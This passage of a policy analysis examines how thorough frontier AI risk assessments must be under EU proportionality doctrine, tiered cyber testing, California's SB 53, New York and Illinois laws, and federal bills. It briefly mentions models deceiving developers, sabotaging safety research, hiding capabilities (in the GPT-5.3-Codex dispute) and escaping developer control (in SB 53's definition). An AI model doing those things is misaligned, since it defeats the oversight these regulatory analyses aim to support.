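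The article grew out of workshops that the AI Office held with its Network of Evaluators, a group of outside specialists. Two of these workshops took place in December 2024 and April 2025, according to the European Commission. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that participants in the April 2025 workshop reviewed one another's evaluations to inform a forthcoming legal act on how the Commission tests models.

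If a company challenged a demand for testing, a court would probably ask only whether the demand was manifestly disproportionate, rather than redo the analysis. *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017) notes that courts usually apply this standard to EU measures and a stricter one to national measures. Mougan and colleagues add that regulators have some discretion when a decision requires a complex technical assessment. The AI Office would therefore have considerable discretion over how much testing is proportionate.

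### Suitability: does the test reveal enough?

A test is suitable if it reaches a minimum level of effectiveness, which Mougan and colleagues measure by how much the test reveals about the risk. They propose four criteria.

An evaluation should be realistic. A cyber evaluation, for instance, should include the incomplete information, odd system configurations and human factors that a real attacker faces. An evaluation should also be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, which it can't do if every model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. It should be specific, meaning that it measures abilities that matter for the risk, and rigorous by the standards of measurement science, so that its results are valid and reliable.

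Many existing tests fall short on at least one of these criteria. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bench-2-CoP* that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks that the EU rules target, so they may not be specific enough. Tests can also lose their sensitivity within a year or two. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it tried, in all ten attempts at each, and concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models.

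This has already misled people. Epoch AI found that some observers thought Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. One cause was that both models were close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. (Another was that some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.)

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* observes that a test on which a model scores near-perfectly can still confirm that the model has reached a certain level of capability. Such a test may be enough if the AI Office only wants to know whether a model is past a danger threshold, but the Office needs a harder test to find out how far past it is.

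The four criteria are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Testing a model on real software is more realistic than giving it prepared exercises, but it's harder to repeat under the same conditions. According to Mougan and colleagues, how far a test must meet each criterion should be judged case by case, with scientific advice.

### Necessity: is there an easier way to learn as much?

A suitable test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes the cost of developing a test and the computing power, time and staff needed to run it. It also includes intrusiveness, for example when testers need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt a service.

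The European Commission's own evaluations could be very intrusive. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can request a model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and as much access as the company's employees have. It can also have the company switch off logs of what the testers do. But the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. If ordinary queries to the model would answer the question equally well, a demand for the weights should fail the necessity test.

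Showing that two tests work "equally well" is hard, because one may be more realistic while the other has a larger sample. Mougan and colleagues propose comparing tests on several measures, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and then judging whether the remaining differences matter for the risk at hand. If they don't, only the less burdensome test is necessary.

The paper illustrates the comparison with a chart of burden against effectiveness. Each testing method is a curve, and each point on the curve is a version of that method, perhaps with more tasks or better tools. Some points are bad choices because another test reveals as much with less effort. The remaining points form the frontier. The suitability step rules out points on the frontier where tests reveal too little, and the balancing step selects one from the rest.

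An evaluation is therefore "necessary" in this sense if no less burdensome method would provide as much information, whether or not the model would be unsafe without the evaluation.

### Three cyber tests

The paper applies this to an attacker who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The paper compares three tests.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2024), in *HonestCyberEval*, use 14 vulnerabilities that the organisers of a competition had planted in Nginx, a popular web server. They hand the model the files that contain the vulnerability, tell it what kind of error to cause, and give it up to 15 attempts. A real attacker would first have to find the right files among thousands. (Mavroudis is also one of the authors of the *Science* article.)

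*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) recreates 25 real software systems with 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In one system, a user can delete another user's project because the software doesn't check who owns it. An AI agent has to detect, exploit or repair a vulnerability. The researchers can make detection easier by giving the agent more information, from the general type of weakness up to the full report by the person who found it.

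*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In the main version of the test, the agent gets a short description of a vulnerability and the unrepaired code, and must write an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one.

| Test | Size | What the model is given | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | 14 planted vulnerabilities in one program | The vulnerable files and the type of error | About £1 to $327 per model |
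| BountyBench | 40 real vulnerabilities in 25 systems | Anything from the code alone to a full report | $5 to $368 per agent for each type of task, and up to tens of hours of work to add a system or task |
| CyberGym | 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects | Usually the code and a short description | About $3,000 for a full run |

Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three tests are necessary, though each is necessary for a different amount of information. To use invented figures, suppose information could be scored out of 100, and HonestCyberEval provided 30 points for $100, BountyBench 60 for $1,000 and CyberGym 80 for $3,000. If the AI Office needed only 30 points, it could not insist on CyberGym, because HonestCyberEval would provide enough for less money. If it needed 80, only CyberGym would be enough. A fourth test that provided 60 points for $2,000 would never be necessary,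 because BountyBench provides as much for half the price.

The same trade-off exists within a single test. Wang and colleagues offer a random subset of 300 CyberGym tasks, which should cost about $600 if cost is proportional to the number of tasks. For a model that solves 18 percent of tasks, the margin of error would be roughly 4 percentage points on the subset and 2 on the full set, so the company would pay five times as much to halve it. That is probably worth the money if the score is close to a danger threshold, but not if it is far from one.

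The necessity step can therefore rule out wasteful tests, but it can't determine how much the AI Office ought to find out. That question of depth is decided at the balancing step.

The article somewhat overstates the case when it describes CyberGym as a highly realistic test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities from start to finish. In the main version, the agent receives a description of the vulnerability, and Wang and colleagues list exploitation as future work. The test covers mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. A harder version without the description fits the attacker in the example better. In that version, an agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5 percent of the target vulnerabilities. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has since extended the approach to cover the process from discovery through repair.

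The comparison is also quickly going out of date. When CyberGym appeared in 2025, the best systems solved about 20 percent of its tasks. In April 2026, two months after the *Science* article, Anthropic reported 83 percent for Mythos Preview. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* says that several companies now claim more than 90 percent, and that some of the remaining failures are due to faults in the test.

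The costs in this example are also tiny for a company that trains frontier models. Few such companies could plausibly object to a $3,000 test, so on these figures the AI Office could ask for all three tests. Proportionality matters much more when a test takes months and needs human participants, as RAND's trial with novice hackers did, or when outsiders want access to a company's model weights. The article would be more useful to a regulator if it worked through one of those cases.

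### Balancing and tiered testing

In the balancing step, the regulator weighs what a test would reveal against its burden. If the burden is clearly excessive, a less burdensome test may be more appropriate, even though it reveals less. Mougan and colleagues name two main considerations.

One factor is the model's risk profile, meaning the latest estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, and how much confidence that estimate deserves. A very uncertain estimate can justify more testing even if the estimated risk is low.

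The other consideration is the company's capacity. A test that OpenAI could run in an afternoon might take a small company weeks. A related question is how far the company caused its own difficulties. A company that had only a week left for testing because it had already announced a launch date would presumably get little sympathy. Capacity seems a weaker consideration than risk, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that makes it. Limited capacity is a better reason for the AI Office to help a company run a test than to excuse the company from it.

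One proposal is to test in tiers, to avoid asking for too much or too little. Testers begin with tests that take little effort, such as multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails simplified tasks, it is unlikely to succeed at real ones, and testing may be able to stop. If the result is inconclusive, the model gets nearly everything right, or there are signs of higher risk, testers move on to more realistic tasks, longer running times and better tools. They continue until they have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk. The Code's lighter-touch tests follow a similar idea but can't replace the full procedure.

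For the cyber example, the AI Office might require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk. HonestCyberEval gives the model so much help that a failure is reassuring, but a success proves little. However, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 13 of the 14 tasks when Ristea and Mavroudis tested it, and a frontier model in late 2026 would hardly ever fail. Using HonestCyberEval as a first screen would do no harm, but it would save almost no work because almost every frontier model would go on to the next tier.

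### How much a light test can prove

Tiered testing depends on the lighter initial test being right when it clears a model. How far a clearance can be trusted depends on three numbers, which the article does not give. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a cheap screening test clears 80 percent of harmless models and catches 95 percent of dangerous ones. Before the test, the AI Office thinks a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Among 2,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 1,900 harmless. The test would clear 1,520 of the harmless models and miss 5 of the dangerous ones. A cleared model therefore has a 5 in 1,525 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.3 percent.

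The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

chance that a cleared model is dangerous = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)h]

Here p is the chance, before screening, that the model is dangerous, c is the share of dangerous models that the screen catches, and h is the share of harmless models that it clears.

| Chance of danger before the test | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models among those cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
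|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5 of 1,525 | 0.3% |
| 40% | 95% | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 40 of 1,560 | 2.6% |
| 40% | 60% | 320 of 1,280 | 25% |

A clearance from the good screen is strong evidence that the low-risk model is safe, but it gives much less assurance about the high-risk one. A quarter of the high-risk models that the poor screen clears are dangerous.

By the same calculation, if the AI Office wanted a model that passed the screen to have at most a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the screen would have to catch about 85 percent of dangerous models when the starting chance was 5 percent, and about 99 percent when it was 40 percent. A light test is enough only if someone knows how often it misses dangerous models, and a model that is more likely to be dangerous needs a test that misses less often.

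Experiments with the three cyber tests show several ways in which a screen could miss:

- Testers may give the model too little time to think. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 7.7 percent of a set of CyberGym tasks with minimal reasoning and 22 percent with a high setting.
- The model may refuse. Zhang and colleagues recorded refusals in 14.1 percent of cases when OpenAI's o3 model ran inside the company's own coding tool, but in 0.37 percent when the same model ran inside theirs.
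- The model may come close without succeeding. In one HonestCyberEval task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the vulnerable spot but never wrote a web address long enough to trigger the error. An attacker could easily have finished the job.

Measuring the miss rate is harder than identifying its causes. Even if a screen caught every dangerous model researchers tried it on, they would need to test 59 such models to be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of dangerous models. There aren't nearly that many. OpenAI, for example, had never placed a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity before GPT-6 Astra.

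A practical substitute is to run the lighter test and a demanding one on the same models, including older and weaker ones, and count how often the lighter test clears a model that the demanding one flags. This can't reveal dangers that both tests miss. Likewise, a second light test adds little if it shares the first one's weaknesses. For example, a model that refuses to help in one set of puzzles will probably refuse in the next.

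### The circularity objection

The balancing step seems circular. The depth of the assessment is supposed to depend on how risky the model is, but nobody knows how risky it is until someone has assessed it. A company could guess that the risk is low, run only a light test for that reason, and then cite the result as evidence that it had guessed correctly.

Mougan and colleagues don't put the objection in these words, but they offer a reply. Testers can make a first estimate from indicators that don't require a finished assessment, such as the model's training data, how its developers built it, and how many people will use it. They then revise the estimate after each tier of testing until they have adequate confidence in it. Mougan and colleagues add that the precautionary principle gives the need for adequate confidence considerable weight in the balancing step, so a company should not be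 able to stop early merely because the next test is expensive.

The reply works when the cheap test flags the model. Suppose a company using the good screen starts with an estimate of 5 percent when the indicators justified 40 percent. If the screen flags the model, the company's estimate rises to 20 percent, when it should be 76 percent. The company is still far too optimistic, but 20 percent is more than enough to justify further tests, which can correct the mistake.

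If the screen clears the model, nothing corrects an error in the starting estimate. The company stops testing because it believes the remaining chance of danger is 0.3 percent, when the correct figure is 4 percent. With the poor screen, it would believe the chance was 2.6 percent when the correct figure was 25 percent. The reply therefore avoids the circularity only if the starting estimate is sound or the screen rarely misses a dangerous model.

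The starting estimate is often the weaker of the two. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining existing benchmarks into a single measure of general capability, which would be a convenient early indicator. But another study in the collection, Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), warns that a model with unremarkable general scores can still have a dangerous tendency, such as helping with cyberattacks. Vanschoren also recommends a tiered approach that reserves the costly safety tests for models that reach a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. The second condition would catch some models that the threshold misses.

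The AI Office could reduce the problem further by treating every frontier model as high-risk until good evidence shows otherwise. That would mean more unnecessary tests, but only for a small number of models. A company that wanted to stop after a light test would then have to show how often that test misses a high-risk model.

The reply is weaker at the top of the scale, where testers can run out of harder tests. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling of nearly all the company's own cyber tests and the outside tests it knew of. External testers then tried the model on simulated company networks and found that its performance kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could process, so their results were only a lower bound on its abilities. Anthropic had learned enough to restrict the model to vetted partners, but not how much more the model could do. Tiered testing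 also can't begin when a hazard has no established test.

### What the authors leave open

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unfinished. They don't know how informative a test must be to count as suitable. They also have no agreed way to decide when two tests are equally effective, so nobody can be certain that the more burdensome one is unnecessary. They want research into making tests cheaper and less intrusive without losing information. They describe weighing information against burden as an open challenge that will require value judgments as well as better metrics.

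A company therefore can't yet use the test to decide when to stop evaluating a model. "Adequate confidence" is as vague as "appropriate", and the paper doesn't specify whether a 4 percent chance of missing a dangerous model would be adequate. The answer should presumably depend on the harm. Four percent might be tolerable for a model that could help with petty fraud but reckless for one that could help shut down a power grid.

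The authors ask researchers who develop tests to document how effective and how burdensome their tests are, and to compare them with the alternatives. Burden is easier to document, and the papers on all three cyber tests already give costs. They also report how many tasks each model solved, but they don't set a score above which a model counts as dangerous, so nobody can yet calculate how often these tests would clear a dangerous model.

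## California, New York and Illinois: laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Under California's frontier AI law, a risk assessment is deep enough if it meets the standard the company wrote for itself. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It doesn't set a number of scenarios or a minimum time for testing. Unlike the EU Code, it also doesn't require the tests to be "appropriate" or "state of the art". New York and Illinois have since passed laws that take the same approach.

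### Which companies and harms the law covers

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, has a few basic duties. The duties on risk assessment apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A new company with rich investors but little revenue could therefore train a very dangerous model without being subject to the risk assessment duties.

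A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

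This definition leaves out some hazards that the EU Code covers. One is the earlier example of amateurs who use a model to send deceptive emails. Together they might cost their victims $2 billion a year, but no single attack would come near $1 billion. A person also directs each attack, so the model is not acting without oversight. SB 53 therefore doesn't require a company to study this hazard, however briefly or thoroughly, unless the company's own framework covers it.

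The word "foreseeable" in SB 53 matters for new hazards because the law has no equivalent of the EU Code's duty to extrapolate from research trends. A developer that never looked for a hazard could argue that nobody could have foreseen it. A court might well reject that argument, since "foreseeable" usually refers to what a reasonable person would have foreseen, but the text does not settle the matter.

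### What a company must write down

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must cover every subject but decides what to say about each. It could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it hires them when it sees a need.

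The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a literal reading, a company could relax a threshold, release a model under the new threshold the next day, and tell the public about the change four weeks later.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments conducted under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps taken to follow the framework. A system card containing this information is enough. The law encourages but does not require companies to match the industry's best practice in these disclosures. It does not require the random samples and detailed justification found in the EU's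 Model Report, so a summary can omit how many attempts a model had at a task and which tools it could use.

SB 53 goes further than the EU Code in one respect. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The EU procedure concentrates on release, whereas a quarterly summary could give officials some warning of dangers that arise earlier, as in the incidents of July 2026. However, the summary is confidential, and because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that has done little assessment would not have much to report.

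The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. No agency has to check whether the redactions were justified.

A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether a large developer has followed its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This may be the most useful provision for anyone concerned about the depth of risk assessments, because although a company can choose to run one weak benchmark, it must be able to defend calling that rigorous testing.

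Only the state attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to test a model or hold back its release. The Office of Emergency Services has to review reports of serious incidents, but nobody has to review the transparency reports. Employees who work on these risks may be the best check available, since the law protects them from retaliation if they report their employer's violations to the attorney general.

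### Why it can pay to promise little

Suppose two companies each spend ten working days testing a new model. In its framework, Company A promised 20 days of testing and an outside evaluator for every severe risk, while Company B promised "testing suited to the model". Only Company A has broken the law, though both models received the same scrutiny. Company A would still have been in breach if it had tested for 15 days, 50% longer than Company B.

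A lawyer for either company would therefore replace numbers with words like "suitable". That also makes the framework less useful to outsiders, who can check a promise of 20 days but not one of suitable testing.

The fine also does little to deter companies from breaking a specific promise. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If Company A's ten missing days of testing would have delayed a product that earns $100,000 a day, the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would only cancel out the gain. The total could be higher, because SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine is at least €15 million for a company of any size.

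Companies also face pressure not to write weak frameworks. Customers, employees and journalists can read the framework, and a company that weakens it has to explain why in public. Signatories of the EU Code need a fairly demanding Framework for the AI Office in any case. But they normally have to publish only a summary of it, so a company could in principle keep its specific commitments in the confidential European document and publish vaguer ones in California.

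SB 53 therefore works best on companies that have already promised a lot. When it passed, the leading developers had published frameworks voluntarily, and the law made those promises legally binding before the companies had much reason to weaken them. The approach is better judged by whether the frameworks stay as specific through several annual revisions than by the number of fines.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

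The first public test came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as "High" risk for cybersecurity. At this level, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards in case a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

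OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI had judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinion that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

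The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this, because an earlier, weaker model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found nothing ambiguous in the same documents. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

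If the case went to court, the judge would have to decide what a company's own sentence meant. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting ambiguous frameworks, but it directs courts to interpret the law itself liberally, in line with its purposes, which might favour the stricter reading. The good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not failures to follow the framework, so it would be of limited help to OpenAI.

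The dispute also shows how little the law regulates the quality of a test. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Whether those substitutes were good enough is the important question for safety, but SB 53 sets no standard for them. The attorney general could challenge OpenAI's reading of its framework much more easily than its choice of tests.

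A law that punishes only broken promises also creates an awkward incentive, because a company can get into more trouble by taking a hazard seriously than by waiting for better evidence. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. OpenAI cautiously applied the High category anyway. Had it waited for proof, the disputed safeguards would not have applied and the Midas Project would have had no case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation embarrassing precisely because SB 53 demands so little.

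### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An earlier version had a substantive standard. Lawfare described it as requiring large developers to put in place "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that killed over 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. A court applying that version would have had to judge whether the company had done enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the bill would have barred some releases outright.

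New York's enacted law stays close to California's. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that all three states have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports more broadly that stricter state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have passed. New York does penalize repeat violations more heavily, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but its law adds little to how the depth of companies' risk assessments is checked.

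Illinois adds an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and most of it takes effect in January 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A large company must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The penalties match New York's, and people harmed by a model can't sue under the act.

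The auditor examines whether the company complied with the act's section on frameworks, and writes a report that describes any failure and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). In the example of the two companies, an auditor would probably discover that Company A had stopped after ten days. Without an audit, this might never become known, since a published summary need not mention how long the tests lasted. Company B would pass, because ten days of testing could well be "suited to the model". An auditor might recommend more testing, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the act, like California's, only encourages best practice in disclosures.

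The audit makes breaking a specific promise riskier but doesn't do the same for a vague one, so it may strengthen the incentive to promise little. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three laws together pull American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. This fairly describes the paperwork, but the two still differ greatly in the depth of assessment they require, because the EU's AI Office can test a model itself and reject a company's view of what is appropriate.

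California had considered audits earlier, in SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, expects that audits could return under the state's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). On 18 November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state published recommendations for further legislation that would go beyond disclosure, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

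### Federal proposals: who would look, and could they stop a release?

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

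OpenAI published its own plan on the same day. The plan would turn the main requirements of the state laws into federal law, override state law, and make every frontier developer submit to an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

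The deadline would in effect set the depth of the evaluation, without any official having decided what depth was enough. Suppose CAISI has the staff for two thorough evaluations a month and companies submit five models. It can examine two properly and let three through unexamined, or give each model 40 percent of the time it needs.

Even so, an evaluation that can't block a release has some value. It would give the government test results that don't depend on the company's choice of tests. And if a company ignored a serious warning and the predicted harm occurred, it couldn't claim that it was unaware of the danger.

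Khan's other objections are harder to answer. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", and there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI would develop these methods with the companies it evaluates. If Congress overrode the state laws before the methods existed, there would be a period with no working state or federal rules.

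Members of Congress have introduced bills that go further. None is law.

| Proposal | Who examines the model or company | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | CAISI | The company must submit the model but can release it whatever the result |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Private verifiers with a federal licence | No approval step, but the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
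| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | The National Security Agency | The company must generally follow the agency's recommendations, but can release if the review is late |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | The company can't release a model until it has submitted it for testing |

The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, and possibly 30 more. Representative Josh Gottheimer, its co-sponsor, argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Khan notes that Anthropic has also proposed a regime, modelled on aircraft approval, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

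The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would do the most to regulate the depth of risk assessments. It would require the same kind of framework as SB 53, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for it. It would also cover companies that SB 53 doesn't, because it counts a developer as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. These developers would need yearly compliance audits, much as in Illinois.

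For the biggest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, a licensed verifier would also assess at least every six months whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report any limits on that access. The company would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was good enough. Company B's vague promise would no longer protect it, because the verifier could judge the promise itself inadequate.

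Verifiers would have some reason to be strict, because the department could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or the models it approved turned out to be too dangerous. But each company would hire its own verifier, so it would have an incentive to look for a lenient one, and the bill gives verifiers almost complete immunity from lawsuits. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the design because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes, without an amendment to the law.

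The bill's definition of "acceptable" is hard to apply, however. The safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and could cause one catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 2 percent, so a verifier who estimated 1 percent would approve it and one who estimated 3 percent would not. No existing test can reliably distinguish between those two figures. The definition also allows a more profitable model to carry a greater risk of mass death, which many people would reject on principle.

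The prospects of all these bills are unclear. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and will probably press for frontier safety legislation, but divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

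### Should the law trust companies first?

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is the fullest defence of California's approach. They argue that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies, which have most of the expertise, are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose how it works, while public bodies verify their claims.

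John Bailey makes a similar case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The RAND trial was out of date within months, which supports his point.

The argument depends on the second half of the slogan, and in SB 53 that half is thin. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no power to demand the test results behind them. A transparency report can also satisfy the law without the details that would reveal how deep an assessment went. If the purpose is to gather evidence for future rules, a requirement to publish those details would produce far more of it at little cost. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation and better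 incident reports, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices still open to the state. (Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.)

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government has to check frontier models itself at first, because no independent private market for this work exists yet. The government could hand the work to approved private firms as they mature, but would always keep the authority to act when they fail. The group also opposes any federal law that overrides state laws without meeting these conditions.

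The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) also starts from the premise that nobody can yet audit a frontier developer credibly, and argues that Illinois's audit requirement is therefore premature. Both groups may be right about the current market. But the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, and firms are unlikely to build up the necessary skills before a law creates customers for them. Khan observes that there are only about five frontier labs, which favours a government team in the meantime, since so few companies hardly need an industry of auditors.

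### Negligence and the danger of keeping records

The older law of negligence could require more than any of these frameworks. It allows someone who suffers harm to claim damages from a person whose failure to take reasonable care caused it. SB 1047 would have written a similar duty into California's AI law by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 after objections from the technology industry. Liability for developers was one of its most controversial provisions, and the Carnegie Endowment found that the bills of 2025 shifted to transparency partly in response.

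Negligence law still applies after the veto. SB 53 states that its duties are in addition to those in other laws. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still lose a lawsuit because the framework was unreasonably weak.

American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Applied to a safety test, it comes to this:

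a company should run the test if its cost < the reduction in the probability of harm × the size of the harm

Suppose a test costs $3 million, and acting on its results would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The test is worth $5 million in expected harm avoided, so a company that skipped it would be careless. If the test would cut the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $1 million, and the company could reasonably skip it. The formula provides a standard for how deep an assessment must be, which SB 53 lacks, although the probabilities are as hard to estimate here as elsewhere.

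A company also cannot rely on its competitors testing no more than it does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing their tows in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs had none at the time. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Negligence has serious weaknesses as a check on the depth of risk assessments. It applies only after someone has been hurt, and the victim must show that better testing would have prevented the harm. That is difficult when a criminal used the model and the company might have released it even after better testing. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company can pay. Khan thinks liability is what would give the other duties in OpenAI's blueprint real consequences, but observes that the blueprint covers it in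 a single principle.

Negligence law also affects what companies write down. Suppose a company lists 12 ways in which people could misuse a model, tests nine and drops three, and a year later one of the three happens. If the company recorded a good reason for dropping it, such as an earlier test in which the model failed every step, that record may be its best defence. Jurors will know that the misuse happened, and a document from before the release is evidence of what the company could reasonably have believed at the time.

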